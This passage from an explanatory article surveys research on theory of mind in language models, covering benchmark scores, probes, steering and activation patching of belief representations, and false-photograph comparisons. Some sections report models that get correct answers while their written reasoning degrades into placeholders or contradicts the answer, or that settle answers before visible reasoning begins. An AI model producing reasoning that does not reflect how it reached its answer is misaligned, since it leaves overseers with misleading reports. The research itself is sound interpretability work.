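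Another benchmark, FANToM, gives credit only if a model answers every question about a conversation correctly. GPT-4o scored 11.1 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.9, which de Haan and colleagues take as a sign that DeepSeek-R1 is more consistent. But GPT-4o reached 40.7 per cent when Kim and colleagues told it to think step by step, so on this test the instruction raised the score as much as training a model to reason did.

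### Why step-by-step prompting once seemed useless

For *ToMBench*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote 2,860 multiple-choice questions covering 31 abilities and gave them to ten models, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The average score on the English questions was 54.4 per cent without the instruction and 54.6 per cent with it. They reported that the instruction "almost never improves" performance, and suggested that a model without a robust theory of mind can't break a social problem into the right steps.

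The average combines gains and losses. Scores on questions about what characters know rose from 34.0 to 40.8 per cent, while scores on questions about desires fell from 53.4 to 50.0 and on questions about beliefs from 58.0 to 56.8. Most of the ten models were small by current standards.

Reasoning models do better on the same benchmark. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them with four ordinary models. Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow the clearest comparison, because each can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights. On ToMBench, reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 67.4 to 72.9 per cent and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 75.4 to 77.5. Training probably explains much of the contrast with 2024. The older models had mostly learned what step-by-step solutions look like, whereas developers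 of reasoning models reward steps that end in correct answers.

The advantage doesn't extend to every test. On ToMATO, which asks about the mental states of people in conversation, the ordinary model did better in every pair that Gong and colleagues compared. On HiToM, where stories involve up to four levels of belief, DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.9 per cent and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, scored 69.4. R1 gained 14 points when the researchers removed the list of possible answers. Its written reasoning had often started from the options and tried to justify one of them, so in this case it gave a useful clue to the problem.

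### Right answers with almost no reasoning

A model can also learn to pass these tests while its written reasoning deteriorates. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on 3,200 questions from HiToM-style and ExploreToM stories. They trained each model in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitation. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 attempts at each question, each with reasoning and an answer. A program rewarded correct answers in the required format, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning made sense. In imitation, the model learned to reproduce the correct answers without any reasoning.

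The training questions went up to three levels of belief. The table gives the scores on new questions with four.

| Model | Before training | Reinforcement | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 23.8% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 25.2% | 89.3% | 86.2% |
| 3 billion | 27.5% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| 7 billion | 28.8% | 82.8% | 94.0% |
| 7 billion, adapted for long texts | 17.8% | 94.5% | 93.7% |

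GPT-4o, a far larger model, scored 46.2 per cent. Training by imitation worked better than training by reinforcement for three of the five models, and the smallest model reached 80.3 per cent with only a quarter of the training questions.

After reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 88.4 per cent less, while its score on the original HiToM questions rose from 40.7 to 79.2 per cent. In one example, the smallest model's entire reasoning was "reasoning process here", a placeholder it had copied from its instructions. The 3-billion-parameter model correctly answered a question about a pumpkin that someone had moved, although it had written that the story mentioned no change in the pumpkin's location. The larger models kept writing at length and usually tracked who had seen what.

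Good reasoning didn't guarantee correct answers either. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the reasoning on the four-level questions for coherence and accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 received the highest rating, 0.83 out of 1, but answered only 58.7 per cent of the questions correctly. The long-text model received 0.72 and answered 94.5 per cent correctly.

Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to solve these benchmarks without the explicit, step-by-step reasoning about minds that the tests were meant to require. One of their stories suggests how. Five people leave a room one after another, and some of them move a tomato before they go. The question is where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is. The answer is a red envelope, because the tomato was there when Ella left, and she left first. A program could get this answer by finding which of the named people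 left first and where the tomato was at that moment. The rule works as well for four people as for three, so a model could still be using it when it succeeds on longer chains than it practised on. *Mind Your Theory* (2024) similarly argues that HiToM and FANToM are hard mainly because they demand complex reasoning, with theory of mind adding little to the difficulty.

The small models may not have used such a rule, since a model that writes no reasoning could still track each person's beliefs in its activations. But the results undermine the assumption that a high score on these benchmarks requires written reasoning. On a test of school mathematics, however, the scores of models trained by imitation fell close to zero, while those of models trained by reinforcement barely fell. Imitation had probably taught the first group to answer at once, which was enough for the belief questions but not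 for the arithmetic.

### Cutting, altering and replacing the steps

A tester can check whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by stopping the model partway and making it answer, changing a statement in the reasoning, or replacing the text with something else. If the answer stays the same in every case, the model probably didn't need the text.

Gong and colleagues came close to such a test on belief questions when they stopped Qwen3's reasoning after a set number of tokens. On HiToM, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.8 per cent without reasoning, 70.6 when it had to answer after at most 1,500 tokens, and 48.1 when it could keep reasoning. The early steps therefore seem to have helped and the later ones to have hurt. Part of the harm may have come from the researchers' usual output limit of 2,048 tokens, because a model that reasoned for too long could have run out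 of room before it answered. DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where that limit falls.

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, cut the reasoning short at many points to see where the answer changed. When someone says "Some boys play", listeners usually infer that the speaker believes not all of them do. Qwen3-8B drew this inference 37 percentage points more often after 128 tokens of reasoning than with none, but 28 points less often when it reasoned to the end. The final answer alone would not show that the model favoured the ordinary interpretation early on and later switched to the strictly logical one.

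Cutting a model's reasoning can make its content seem more important than it is, because the cut also changes the length and form of the text. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studied models deciding whether to intervene, found that cutting the reasoning changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought the decisions back towards the originals, so the content had a modest effect. Gong and colleagues did not use a filler control. The usefulness of this test also depends on the task. According to *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), late steps are often padding when the answer is simple, but contain real computation when the problem is harder.

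Lu and colleagues gave the long-text model's reasoning on belief questions to GPT-4o-mini, whose score on the four-level questions rose from 30.5 to 91.8 per cent. When they removed the final sentence of the reasoning, the score was still 77.3 per cent. The reasoning contained useful information, but this doesn't show that the model that wrote it relied on it. Removing the final sentence also doesn't always remove the answer. In the tomato story, the reasoning states several times before the end that Ella thinks the tomato is in the red envelope.

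Misleading reasons can also lead a model to change right answers to wrong ones. Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-ToM*, tested Jev, a model that chooses from a list of options, on theory-of-mind questions it had previously answered correctly. It got 96.4 per cent right when they asked again. When they attached a reason for a wrong answer to the right one, and a reason for the right answer to a wrong one, it got 25.3 per cent. Neutral text made no difference. Because the researchers supplied the reasons, the experiment shows that Jev responds to reasons in its prompt, but not whether a reasoning model depends on the reasons it writes itself.

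A more direct test would change the model's own statement about what a character saw. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) similarly inserted hints into models' reasoning, and *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) inserted wrong steps into solutions to mathematical problems, but neither tested false beliefs. In Nadia's case, the tester could change "she was in the garden" to "she watched from the doorway" and let the model continue. If the model then answered "rucksack", its answer depended on the changed statement. If it still answered "drawer", it might have ignored the change, or checked the story and corrected the mistake.

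*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reviews research which found that a model's final answer can often be read from its activations before it starts writing its reasoning, or early in that reasoning. In late 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An OpenAI study found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. When a model answers a false-belief question without visible reasoning, testers have no written steps to cut or change, so they have to examine its activations to learn how it reached the answer.

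## Whether beliefs are represented inside the model and drive its answers

After a model processes the story in which Tom moves Nadia's sunglasses while she is in the garden, its activations may contain a record that she thinks the sunglasses are still in the drawer. A researcher looking for this record has to settle two separate questions: whether Nadia's belief can be worked out from the activations alone, and whether the model uses that information when it answers. Activations can contain information that plays no part in the answer, just as a laptop's heat shows how hard it is working but isn't used in its computations.

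### Reading a belief from a list of numbers

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Researchers run the model on many stories, record the activations at one place in it, label each story with what the character believes, and train the probe to predict the labels. The usual type is linear:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

Here *x* is the list of activations and *w* is a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and turns the sum into a probability. For example, with two activations, training might produce the weights 2 and −1 and the constant −0.5. If a story gives the activations 1.2 and 0.4, the sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the probe gives a probability of 0.82 that the character believes a given statement. Activations of 0.3 and 1.1 give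 a sum of −1.0 and a probability of 0.27. The calculation is the same for real lists, which contain thousands of numbers.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained such probes on the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct, using stories from BigToM, a test set built from templates. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers added a statement about the milk to each version and recorded the model's activations at the statement's last token.

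| | "The pitcher contains almond milk" | "The pitcher contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | true, and she believes it | false, and she doesn't believe it |
| Noor misses the swap | true, but she doesn't believe it | false, but she believes it |

They trained a separate probe on each attention head. Probes on many heads accurately predicted whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not predict whether Noor believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80 per cent of the time.

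That result means the best heads must contain at least part of an already computed combination of two facts, what Noor saw and which milk the statement names. Whether she believes the statement depends on both. If a head held the two facts only separately, each in its own direction, a linear probe could get at most three of the four cases in the table right, or 75 per cent. However, the absence rule combines the same facts, because it matches "she missed it" with "the old contents", so the result doesn't show whether the model has computed a belief or applied that rule.

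### Why a high score needs controls

A probe with thousands of weights may fit accidents in its training stories. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, checked for this in 12 models with 70 million to 70 billion weights, using probes with up to 16,385 adjustable numbers. They trained new probes on randomly shuffled labels, which were unrelated to what Noor believed. A high score would have come from a probe's flexibility alone, but all the new probes scored at chance. The researchers also trained probes on only the few directions in which the activations varied most. These probes had far fewer weights but kept most of the accuracy.

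Shuffling the labels doesn't rule out every shortcut, because it breaks their link with anything else in the story too, including phrases such as "does not see". Another useful baseline would be a probe that receives only the words of the story. If it did as well as a probe on the activations, the model might have added nothing to what was already in the text. In the smallest model Bortoletto and colleagues tested, which had only 70 million weights, a probe on the activations could tell whether a statement was true 95 per cent of the time. This task may require very little understanding, because the true statement in both versions of Noor's story is the one that names the second milk.

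A low probe score can also mislead. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from its activations. A linear probe was right 32 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 28 per cent for a probe trained on random labels. A probe that could also pick out the relevant tokens reached 88 per cent, so the activations did contain information about the answers that the linear probe missed.

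### Size, further training and stray words

Bortoletto and colleagues found that characters' beliefs were much harder to read than facts. Probes were about 80 per cent accurate on the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 but only about 60 per cent accurate on Pythia, a model of similar size trained on roughly a seventh as much text. Fine-tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or hold a conversation, raised accuracy by up to 29 points for the smallest Llama 2 but made little difference for the largest, which has 70 billion weights.

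The researchers then varied the prompt in ways that would not change what a person thinks Noor believes. They put ten random tokens before the statement, added an irrelevant statement from another story, or specified that the statement was about the end of the story. Each change generally made her belief harder to read, even the third, which they had expected to help. Accuracy on the facts stayed at about 95 per cent or higher. Only stating at the outset that Noor believed the pitcher contained oat milk made her belief easier to read, but that sentence almost gives away the answer for the version in which she misses the swap.

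*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extended this approach to models that take in images or video as well as text, using characters in a simple two-dimensional grid. Many attention heads in LLaVA-Next-Video carried readable information about the main character's belief, but only a small group did in Mistral. The grid's simplicity may explain the difference.

### Pushing the activations towards a belief

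To find out whether a model uses such information, researchers can change its activations and see whether its answers change. In steering, they add a chosen direction while the model is answering:

new activation = old activation + α · s · θ

Here θ is the direction, *s* is how much the activations normally vary along it, and α sets the strength of the push. Zhu and colleagues took their most effective direction from a probe that distinguished all four cases in Noor's table. This direction pushed the activations towards the case in which Noor believes a false statement. They asked the models to choose between two answers about what characters believed, and used random directions as a control.

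| Model and direction added | True belief | False belief | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, "false but she believes it" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek 7B, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek 7B, random | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek 7B, "false but she believes it" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Without steering, Mistral usually answered with the actual state of the world, whether or not the character knew about it. Steering nearly doubled the share of stories it got right in both versions, so it can't simply have made Mistral give the false-belief answer every time. A better explanation is that Mistral already distinguished the two versions internally, but a strong bias towards the actual state of the world kept this from showing in its answers. Steering made DeepSeek better on false beliefs but worse on true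 ones, and the share of stories it got right in both versions hardly changed.

Pushing Mistral only towards "Noor believes this statement" had almost no effect on its scores, so the most obvious candidate for a belief direction didn't drive the answers on its own. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's representation of reality outweighed the change.

Bortoletto and colleagues steered the Llama 2 models without using probes. They averaged the difference in activations between matched examples, such as a story followed by the right or the wrong belief statement, and added this average to the model's activations as it answered. The share of stories that the 13-billion-parameter chat model got right in both versions rose from 47 to 91 per cent.

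For the base model of that size, they report 85 per cent on true beliefs, 88 on false beliefs and 66 on both. These scores can't all come from the same steering setting, because a model that fails 15 per cent of one version and 12 per cent of the other must still get at least 73 per cent of the pairs right. The researchers probably chose the best setting separately for each score. The score for both versions, which rose from 35 to 66 per cent, is therefore the safest measure of the gain.

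### Copying activations from one story to another

Activation patching gives a researcher more control, because the new activations come from the model's own processing of another story. With Nadia's story, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the version in which Nadia is away. It answers "drawer".
2. Run it on the version in which she watches from the doorway. It answers "rucksack". Save its activations.
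3. Run the first version again, but at one layer and one token, such as the last token of the question, replace the activations with the saved ones.
4. Let the model finish and check whether it now answers "rucksack".
5. Repeat this at other layers and tokens, and with many other pairs of stories.

Suppose log P(drawer) − log P(rucksack) is 1.4 when Nadia is away and −1.4 when she watches. If a patch changes the first score from 1.4 to −0.9, it closes 82 per cent of the gap between the two versions (2.3 of 2.8 points). Researchers often report the share of story pairs in which the answer changes as they predicted instead of this percentage.

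If patching activations from one run into another changes the model's answer, those activations affect the answer, which no probe can show. But the change doesn't show what the activations represent. By the last layers, the activations at the final token may already encode the answer, such as "rucksack", so patching them would only copy that answer across. A patch that produces an answer neither run gave is much more informative.

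### How a model retrieves what Carla believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) obtained such a result in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains and should answer "coffee". They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered correctly 95.7 per cent of the time on such stories. Each test used 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly.

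According to this account, the model numbers the characters, containers and drinks separately, in order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each number one, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each number two. At the word "coffee", the model stores the numbers of Carla, the cup and the coffee. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their numbers reach the last token. Attention matches these copies to the numbers stored at "coffee" and retrieves the drink's number, two. The model then uses that number in the same way to retrieve the word "coffee".

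Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback. Working this way makes sense because a model processes the story before it reaches the question and can't prepare an answer to every possible question.

To test the account, the researchers wrote a second story in which Carla fills the cup with tea and then Bob fills the bottle with water. They asked the same question, and the answer was now "tea". They copied the activations at the last token from this run into the run with beer and coffee.

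| Layers at which they copied | New answer | What the activations apparently carried |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | beer | "the first drink" |
| After 56 | tea | the word "tea" |

Beer is the wrong answer to the original question, and the second story doesn't mention it. It appears because Carla's drink comes first in the second story, and the first drink in the original story is beer. The effect was consistent across layers 34 to 52, and copying "tea" after layer 56 worked in all 80 cases.

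The researchers also tested the link between characters and drinks. They reversed the order of the two sentences without changing any names or drinks, then copied the activations at "beer" and "coffee" from the reordered story to the same words in the original. The answer flipped from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably at layers 33 to 38. If the activations had encoded only the words, the answer should have stayed the same, so they must also have encoded which character went with which drink.

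### When one character can see another

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer about what he believes the cup contains changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues tried to produce this change by patching. Copying only the activations of the sentence about who can see whom worked at layers 10 to 23. Copying only those of the question and answer worked after layer 31. In between, neither worked alone, but copying both did. We would expect this if the model stores two matching markers at this stage, one in each set of activations, and retrieval fails when only one of them changes. The model seems to retrieve Carla's number, though stories with only two characters can't confirm this.

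These experiments are strong evidence that the model does more than complete a familiar plot. The numbering works for any names and drinks, and the researchers could predict even the model's odd answers. They found the same mechanism in two other models, one of them with 405 billion weights.

But nobody in the restaurant stories has a false belief. Bob either knows what is in the cup or doesn't. Without the sentence about who can see whom, "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?" The prompt also explained that characters form beliefs only by acting or observing, so the model didn't have to supply that principle itself. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, which does include false beliefs, so their absence from the restaurant stories is less of a limitation.

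### Where a perfect probe reads the wrong thing

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied shorter texts in which belief and reality conflict, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They looked for a small set of directions in the activations that controlled which colour the model said Anna believed the cup was. In models from three families, changing these directions also changed answers about the cup's real colour, with 87 to 95 per cent of the largest possible effect. Directions that stored specifically what Anna believed should have left those answers unchanged, so these directions evidently held a colour without marking it as believed or real.

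Yet in one of the models, a probe at the colour words could perfectly distinguish the believed colour from the real one in layers 1 to 28. The part of the activations that carried this distinction did not control the colour in the answer. A researcher who had used only the probe could easily have concluded that the model stored Anna's belief there.

Steele and colleagues found a few directions in the model's activations at the end of the question that select whether it answers with the belief or with reality. They copied the activations along these directions from a text about someone's belief about a different object, in a different colour, into a question about the cup. The answer changed from red to blue, the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and never to the colour of the other object. The copied directions therefore carried an instruction to report the belief, but no particular colour.

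They also removed these directions while the model processed an ordinary text. This tests whether the model relies on them, which a patch may not show because it can force a change through a route that the model doesn't normally use. In OLMo 2, removing the directions for belief lowered accuracy on questions about what Anna thinks from 95.6 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect.

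In other stories, the model had to infer the belief. Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model changed its answer about her belief in 99 per cent of cases. The model represented a colour inferred in this way along mostly the same directions as one stated in the text.

### What the word "thinks" does

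A direction can control answers about belief without tracking what anyone knows. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 models with public weights on the 192 passages about David's wine and similar plots. Larger models did better than smaller ones when the character had missed the move, but worse when the character had watched it. The wording of the last sentence strongly affected the results. The table shows how often OLMo 2 chose the right place at the end of the main stage of its training.

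| Passage | 1 billion weights | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David was away, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| David was away, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| David watched, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| David watched, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |

After "thinks", the 13-billion-weight model named the old place in 94 per cent of the passages in which the character was away and 81 per cent of those in which the character had watched the move, so the character's absence changed its answers only slightly. With the verb for going to fetch the object, it did much better on true beliefs and much worse on false ones. The researchers checked that the passages weren't in OLMo 2's training text, so it can't have memorised the answers. Like Trott and colleagues, they suspect that the models have learned to associate "thinks" with mistaken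 beliefs.

Across the 17 models, those trained to follow instructions were more accurate overall than base models and had less trouble with false beliefs after action verbs. Models trained to reason also improved overall but did worse on these false beliefs and on true beliefs. Longer reasoning lowered o3-mini's scores on true beliefs.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues then isolated a "think" direction in the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 Instruct by subtracting the activations for passages with an action verb from those for the matching passages with "thinks". For each of the 12 plots, they calculated the direction from the other 11, to exclude the plot they were testing. In sentences with an action verb, adding the direction in layers 10 to 12 pushed the model towards the old place whatever the character knew. This made the model more accurate when the character had been away and less accurate when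 the character had watched. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effects.

The paired sentences also differ in other ways. In one, the wine is "in" the garage, and in the other, David fetches it "from" there, so the direction may contain more than the meaning of "thinks". But if the researchers had used only false-belief passages, they could have mistaken it for a direction that improves theory of mind. DeepSeek's results in the study by Zhu and colleagues should be read with the same caution.

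### When an internal record would count as a belief

Philosophers have proposed standards for deciding whether something in a model deserves to be called a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, are concerned with what a model itself believes, such as whether it internally marks "New Orleans is in Louisiana" as true. With people, we can find out which of two events somebody thinks more likely by offering a dollar if one of them happens and letting the person choose which. A model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and change its activations far more precisely than anyone can inspect or change a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation that meets four requirements, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

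- **Accuracy:** It is mostly right about things the model is in a position to know.
- **Coherence:** Its contents fit together logically. It doesn't mark a sentence and its negation as both true, for example.
- **Uniformity:** It works in the same way across subjects, and doesn't need one code for geography and another for chemistry.
- **Use:** The model relies on it to produce its output.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied these requirements to large models' representations of truth. They found strong evidence of accuracy and use, and moderate coherence. Using probes trained on varied data, they also found directions for truth that were consistent across topics.

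A model could have beliefs of its own without attributing any to Nadia, so the requirements need adapting. A record of her belief should follow what she saw and heard, rule out the places where she thinks her sunglasses aren't, work the same way for other people and objects, and affect what the model says about her. The use requirement has the best support, from the patching experiments on short texts. Support for accuracy is weaker, because a few stray words can make a character's belief harder to read from the model's internal states. Coherence has the least evidence.

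The evidence for uniformity is mixed. Steele and colleagues found that the directions that select Anna's belief in sentences with "believes" also work with "reckons" and "is convinced". Zhu and colleagues found a direction using questions about characters' beliefs, then used it to steer Mistral on two other types of question. Accuracy on false beliefs rose from 30 to 40 per cent when Mistral had to predict what a character would do, and from 22 to 38 per cent when it had to infer a belief from an action. On the inference questions, however, accuracy on true beliefs fell from 91 to 73 per cent. This is some evidence that Mistral uses one representation for both prediction and inference, as Muchovej and colleagues' standard requires, but the gains are modest.

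### A record of the story or a model of a mind

A system could meet all four requirements without attributing beliefs to anyone. A file-sharing service, for instance, records which version of a document each colleague last opened. If Tom edits a paragraph after Nadia closes the document, the service can report that her version is out of date and show the text she saw. Its records are accurate and consistent, have the same format for every colleague and document, and determine who receives a notification. Few people would say the service understands that Nadia has a false belief.

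The same objection applies to the models, because numbering characters and matching them with drinks is a good way to keep track of any story, whether or not it involves minds. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the mechanism they found amounts to belief. They also note that they didn't test whether a model can predict an action from a belief.

Defenders can accept the similarity. People may also use the same memory to track what others have seen and who owns which coat, and we don't conclude that they lack theory of mind. On a functionalist view, how the record works with other information matters more. The file-sharing service has no record of what Nadia wants and can't predict what she will do. A record of her belief should combine with information about her desires to predict her actions, and it should change whenever she learns something, whether she sees it, hears it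 or reads it in a note.

Patching could test both requirements. A researcher would change the activations suspected of recording where Nadia thinks her sunglasses are, then ask the model where she will look, what she would tell a friend who wanted to borrow them, whether an empty drawer would surprise her and whether Tom still needs to tell her about the move. If a single patch changed all four answers to fit the new belief, that would be good evidence that they depend on one record. The researcher could then have Nadia learn about the move in a way no earlier story had used, perhaps from a photograph on Tom's phone, and check whether the same directions in the activations changed.

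## Whether the mechanism is specific to minds

Suppose a researcher finds activations that record where Nadia thinks her sunglasses are. The same activations might also record where the sunglasses are in an old photograph of the room. If so, the model would have a general way of handling outdated information, and would use it for people's beliefs among other things. Psychologists disagreed about whether people work this way long before anyone asked whether language models do.

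### Photographs that are out of date

Deborah Zaitchik introduced the false-photograph task in 1990. In a version of Nadia's story, someone takes an instant photograph of the sunglasses in the drawer, and Tom moves them to the rucksack while the picture develops. The test question is where the sunglasses are in the photograph. The answer is the drawer, as in the false-belief story, but the question isn't about anyone's beliefs.

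Zaitchik found that young children did no better with photographs than with beliefs, which suggests that their difficulty isn't specific to minds. But according to *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, autistic children, and deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign, reliably pass photograph tasks but struggle with belief tasks. However, these children were also older.

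Brain scans provided the best-known evidence for a brain mechanism specific to reasoning about minds. In *People thinking about thinking people*, Saxe and Kanwisher (2003) scanned adults as they read short stories. In one belief story, Emily wrongly believes that John's Ford is a Porsche. In one photograph story, the wind blows an apple off a tree after someone has photographed it there. A region where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, behind and above the ear, responded more to the belief stories. In seven people whose region had already been located using other stories, its signal rose by 1.6 per cent for beliefs and 0.7 per cent for photographs. In further tests, the region responded no more to descriptions of people's appearance than to descriptions of objects, but it responded more to stories about what people wanted. Saxe and Kanwisher concluded that the region is specifically involved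 in reasoning about the contents of minds.

Their participants took slightly longer to answer the photograph questions, so the belief stories can't have produced more activity just by being harder. Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta (2011), in *False belief vs. false photographs*, used the same difference in difficulty to argue against the conclusion. They found that questions about what a photograph showed were the hardest, and that people with better working memory answered them more accurately. Activity in the right-hand region falls as memory load rises, so the photograph stories may have lowered it, rather than the belief stories having raised it.

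*Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind* (Mitchell, 2008) raised a second challenge. Twenty people read the same kind of stories and did a task in which an arrow predicted where an asterisk would appear, but pointed to the wrong side a quarter of the time. The region that responded more to stories about beliefs than to stories about photographs also responded differently to misleading and correct arrows. Later scans suggested that the two tasks use neighbouring but distinct regions.

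The psychologist Josef Perner objected to the comparison. An old photograph isn't false, because it correctly shows how things were, whereas Nadia's belief is about where her sunglasses are now. Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2007), in *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients*, designed a test to meet this objection. In a silent video, a woman sees which of two identical boxes holds an object. A man swaps the boxes while she is away, and she returns and marks the wrong one as a clue for the viewer. In the other version, the clue is a photograph taken before the swap. In both, to work out where the object is now, the viewer must recognise that the clue is misleading.

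Of 11 people with brain damage, four passed both versions and seven failed both. Three of the seven did well on control trials that made similar demands on memory and attention, so those demands probably don't explain their errors. Apperly and colleagues could not tell whether these three had lost a general reasoning process or one specialised for representations such as beliefs and photographs. They thought two separate deficits were possible but less plausible. Their results don't contradict the scans, since reasoning about beliefs may need one process that is also used for photographs and another that isn't. In *The neuroscience of theory of mind*, Saxe (2006) asks whether false-belief tasks require something specific to minds in addition to general abilities such as language and memory.

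### Food trucks, photographs and Python

Sahin and colleagues investigated this question in two language models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and, for part of the work, Google's Gemma-2-27B-it. In one of their stories, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Once she is out of sight, Bob moves the truck to Juniper Lane. The model has to say where Alice would go to find it. In the true-belief version, she watches Bob move the truck. In the photograph versions, a photographer replaces Alice and takes a picture of the truck either before or after the move.

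The third task is a short program in the language Python:

```
a = ['D', 'R', '8']
b = a.copy()
a[1] = 'S'
```

Python counts from zero, so the last line changes the second item of list *a* from R to S. The model has to output the value of b[1]. Because *b* is a separate copy, the answer is still R. If the second line were "b = a", *b* would be an alias, another name for the same list, and the answer would be S. The copy corresponds to Alice missing the move, and the alias to Alice watching it.

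The researchers arranged the texts in matched pairs of three kinds. The food truck shows how these work:

| What differs | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Alice is up to date | Elm to Juniper, she misses it: Elm | Juniper to Elm, she watches: Elm |
| The right answer | Elm to Juniper, she misses it: Elm | Juniper to Elm, she misses it: Juniper |
| Both | Elm to Juniper, she misses it: Elm | Elm to Juniper, she watches: Juniper |

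They then used activation patching on one attention head at a time, copying its output at the last token of one text into the other. In the first row, the right answer to both texts is Elm. If a head carries the fact that Alice's information is out of date, copying its output into the second text should still push the model towards Juniper, where the truck in that text started. A head that carries only the word "Elm" should not do this. In the second row, copying the word should push the model towards Elm, while copying Alice's status should change nothing.

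A mediation score measures the size of each push:

s = [L<sub>patched</sub>(predicted) − L<sub>patched</sub>(correct)] − [L<sub>original</sub>(predicted) − L<sub>original</sub>(correct)]

*L* is a logit, the raw value that a model gives a possible next token before converting these values into probabilities. "Correct" is the right answer for the text that receives the patch, and "predicted" is the answer that the patch should favour if the head carries the information in question. If Elm leads Juniper by 5 logits before the patch and by 3 after it, and Juniper is the predicted answer, the score is −3 − (−5) = 2. Each one-point increase in the score multiplies the odds of the predicted answer over the correct one by about 2.7.

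### Separate heads for being out of date and for the answer

Qwen has 1,920 attention heads in 48 layers. The heads with the largest effect on whether Alice counted as up to date were mostly in layers 29 to 35. Sahin and colleagues call them divergence heads because they respond to a difference between a representation and the current state of the world. The heads that retrieved the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46, and only five heads in the belief task belonged to both groups.

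If the two groups do separate jobs, a head's effect when both the divergence and the answer change should be roughly the sum of its effects when each changes alone. Across all 1,920 heads, this sum had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured effect, compared with 0.81 for the divergence effects alone and 0.72 for the answer effects alone. In Gemma, the sum's correlation was 0.99.

The divergence heads were mostly the same in all three tasks. The correlation between heads' effects was 0.90 for beliefs and code, 0.85 for photographs and code, and 0.76 for beliefs and photographs. Most heads have almost no effect on any of the tasks, so a few strong ones largely determine these correlations.

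Even if the same heads matter in two tasks, they could carry different information in each. The researchers therefore calculated how the outputs of 22 of Qwen's divergence heads differed, on average, between outdated and up-to-date texts in each task. They then added these differences to the heads' outputs while Qwen answered questions about beliefs, and measured how far its preference moved towards the wrong answer.

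| Source of the added direction | Shift in answers about beliefs |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | 20.9 logits |
| Photographs | 23.2 logits |
| Python code | 15.6 logits |

Each figure is the shift beyond that of a random direction of the same length. Even a shift of 15.6 logits multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about six million. Adding the same directions to the wrong heads shifted the answer by less than 1 logit. Transfer to the other tasks was weaker. On questions about code, for example, directions from beliefs had 36 per cent of the effect of directions from code. The tasks therefore share much, but not all, of this signal.

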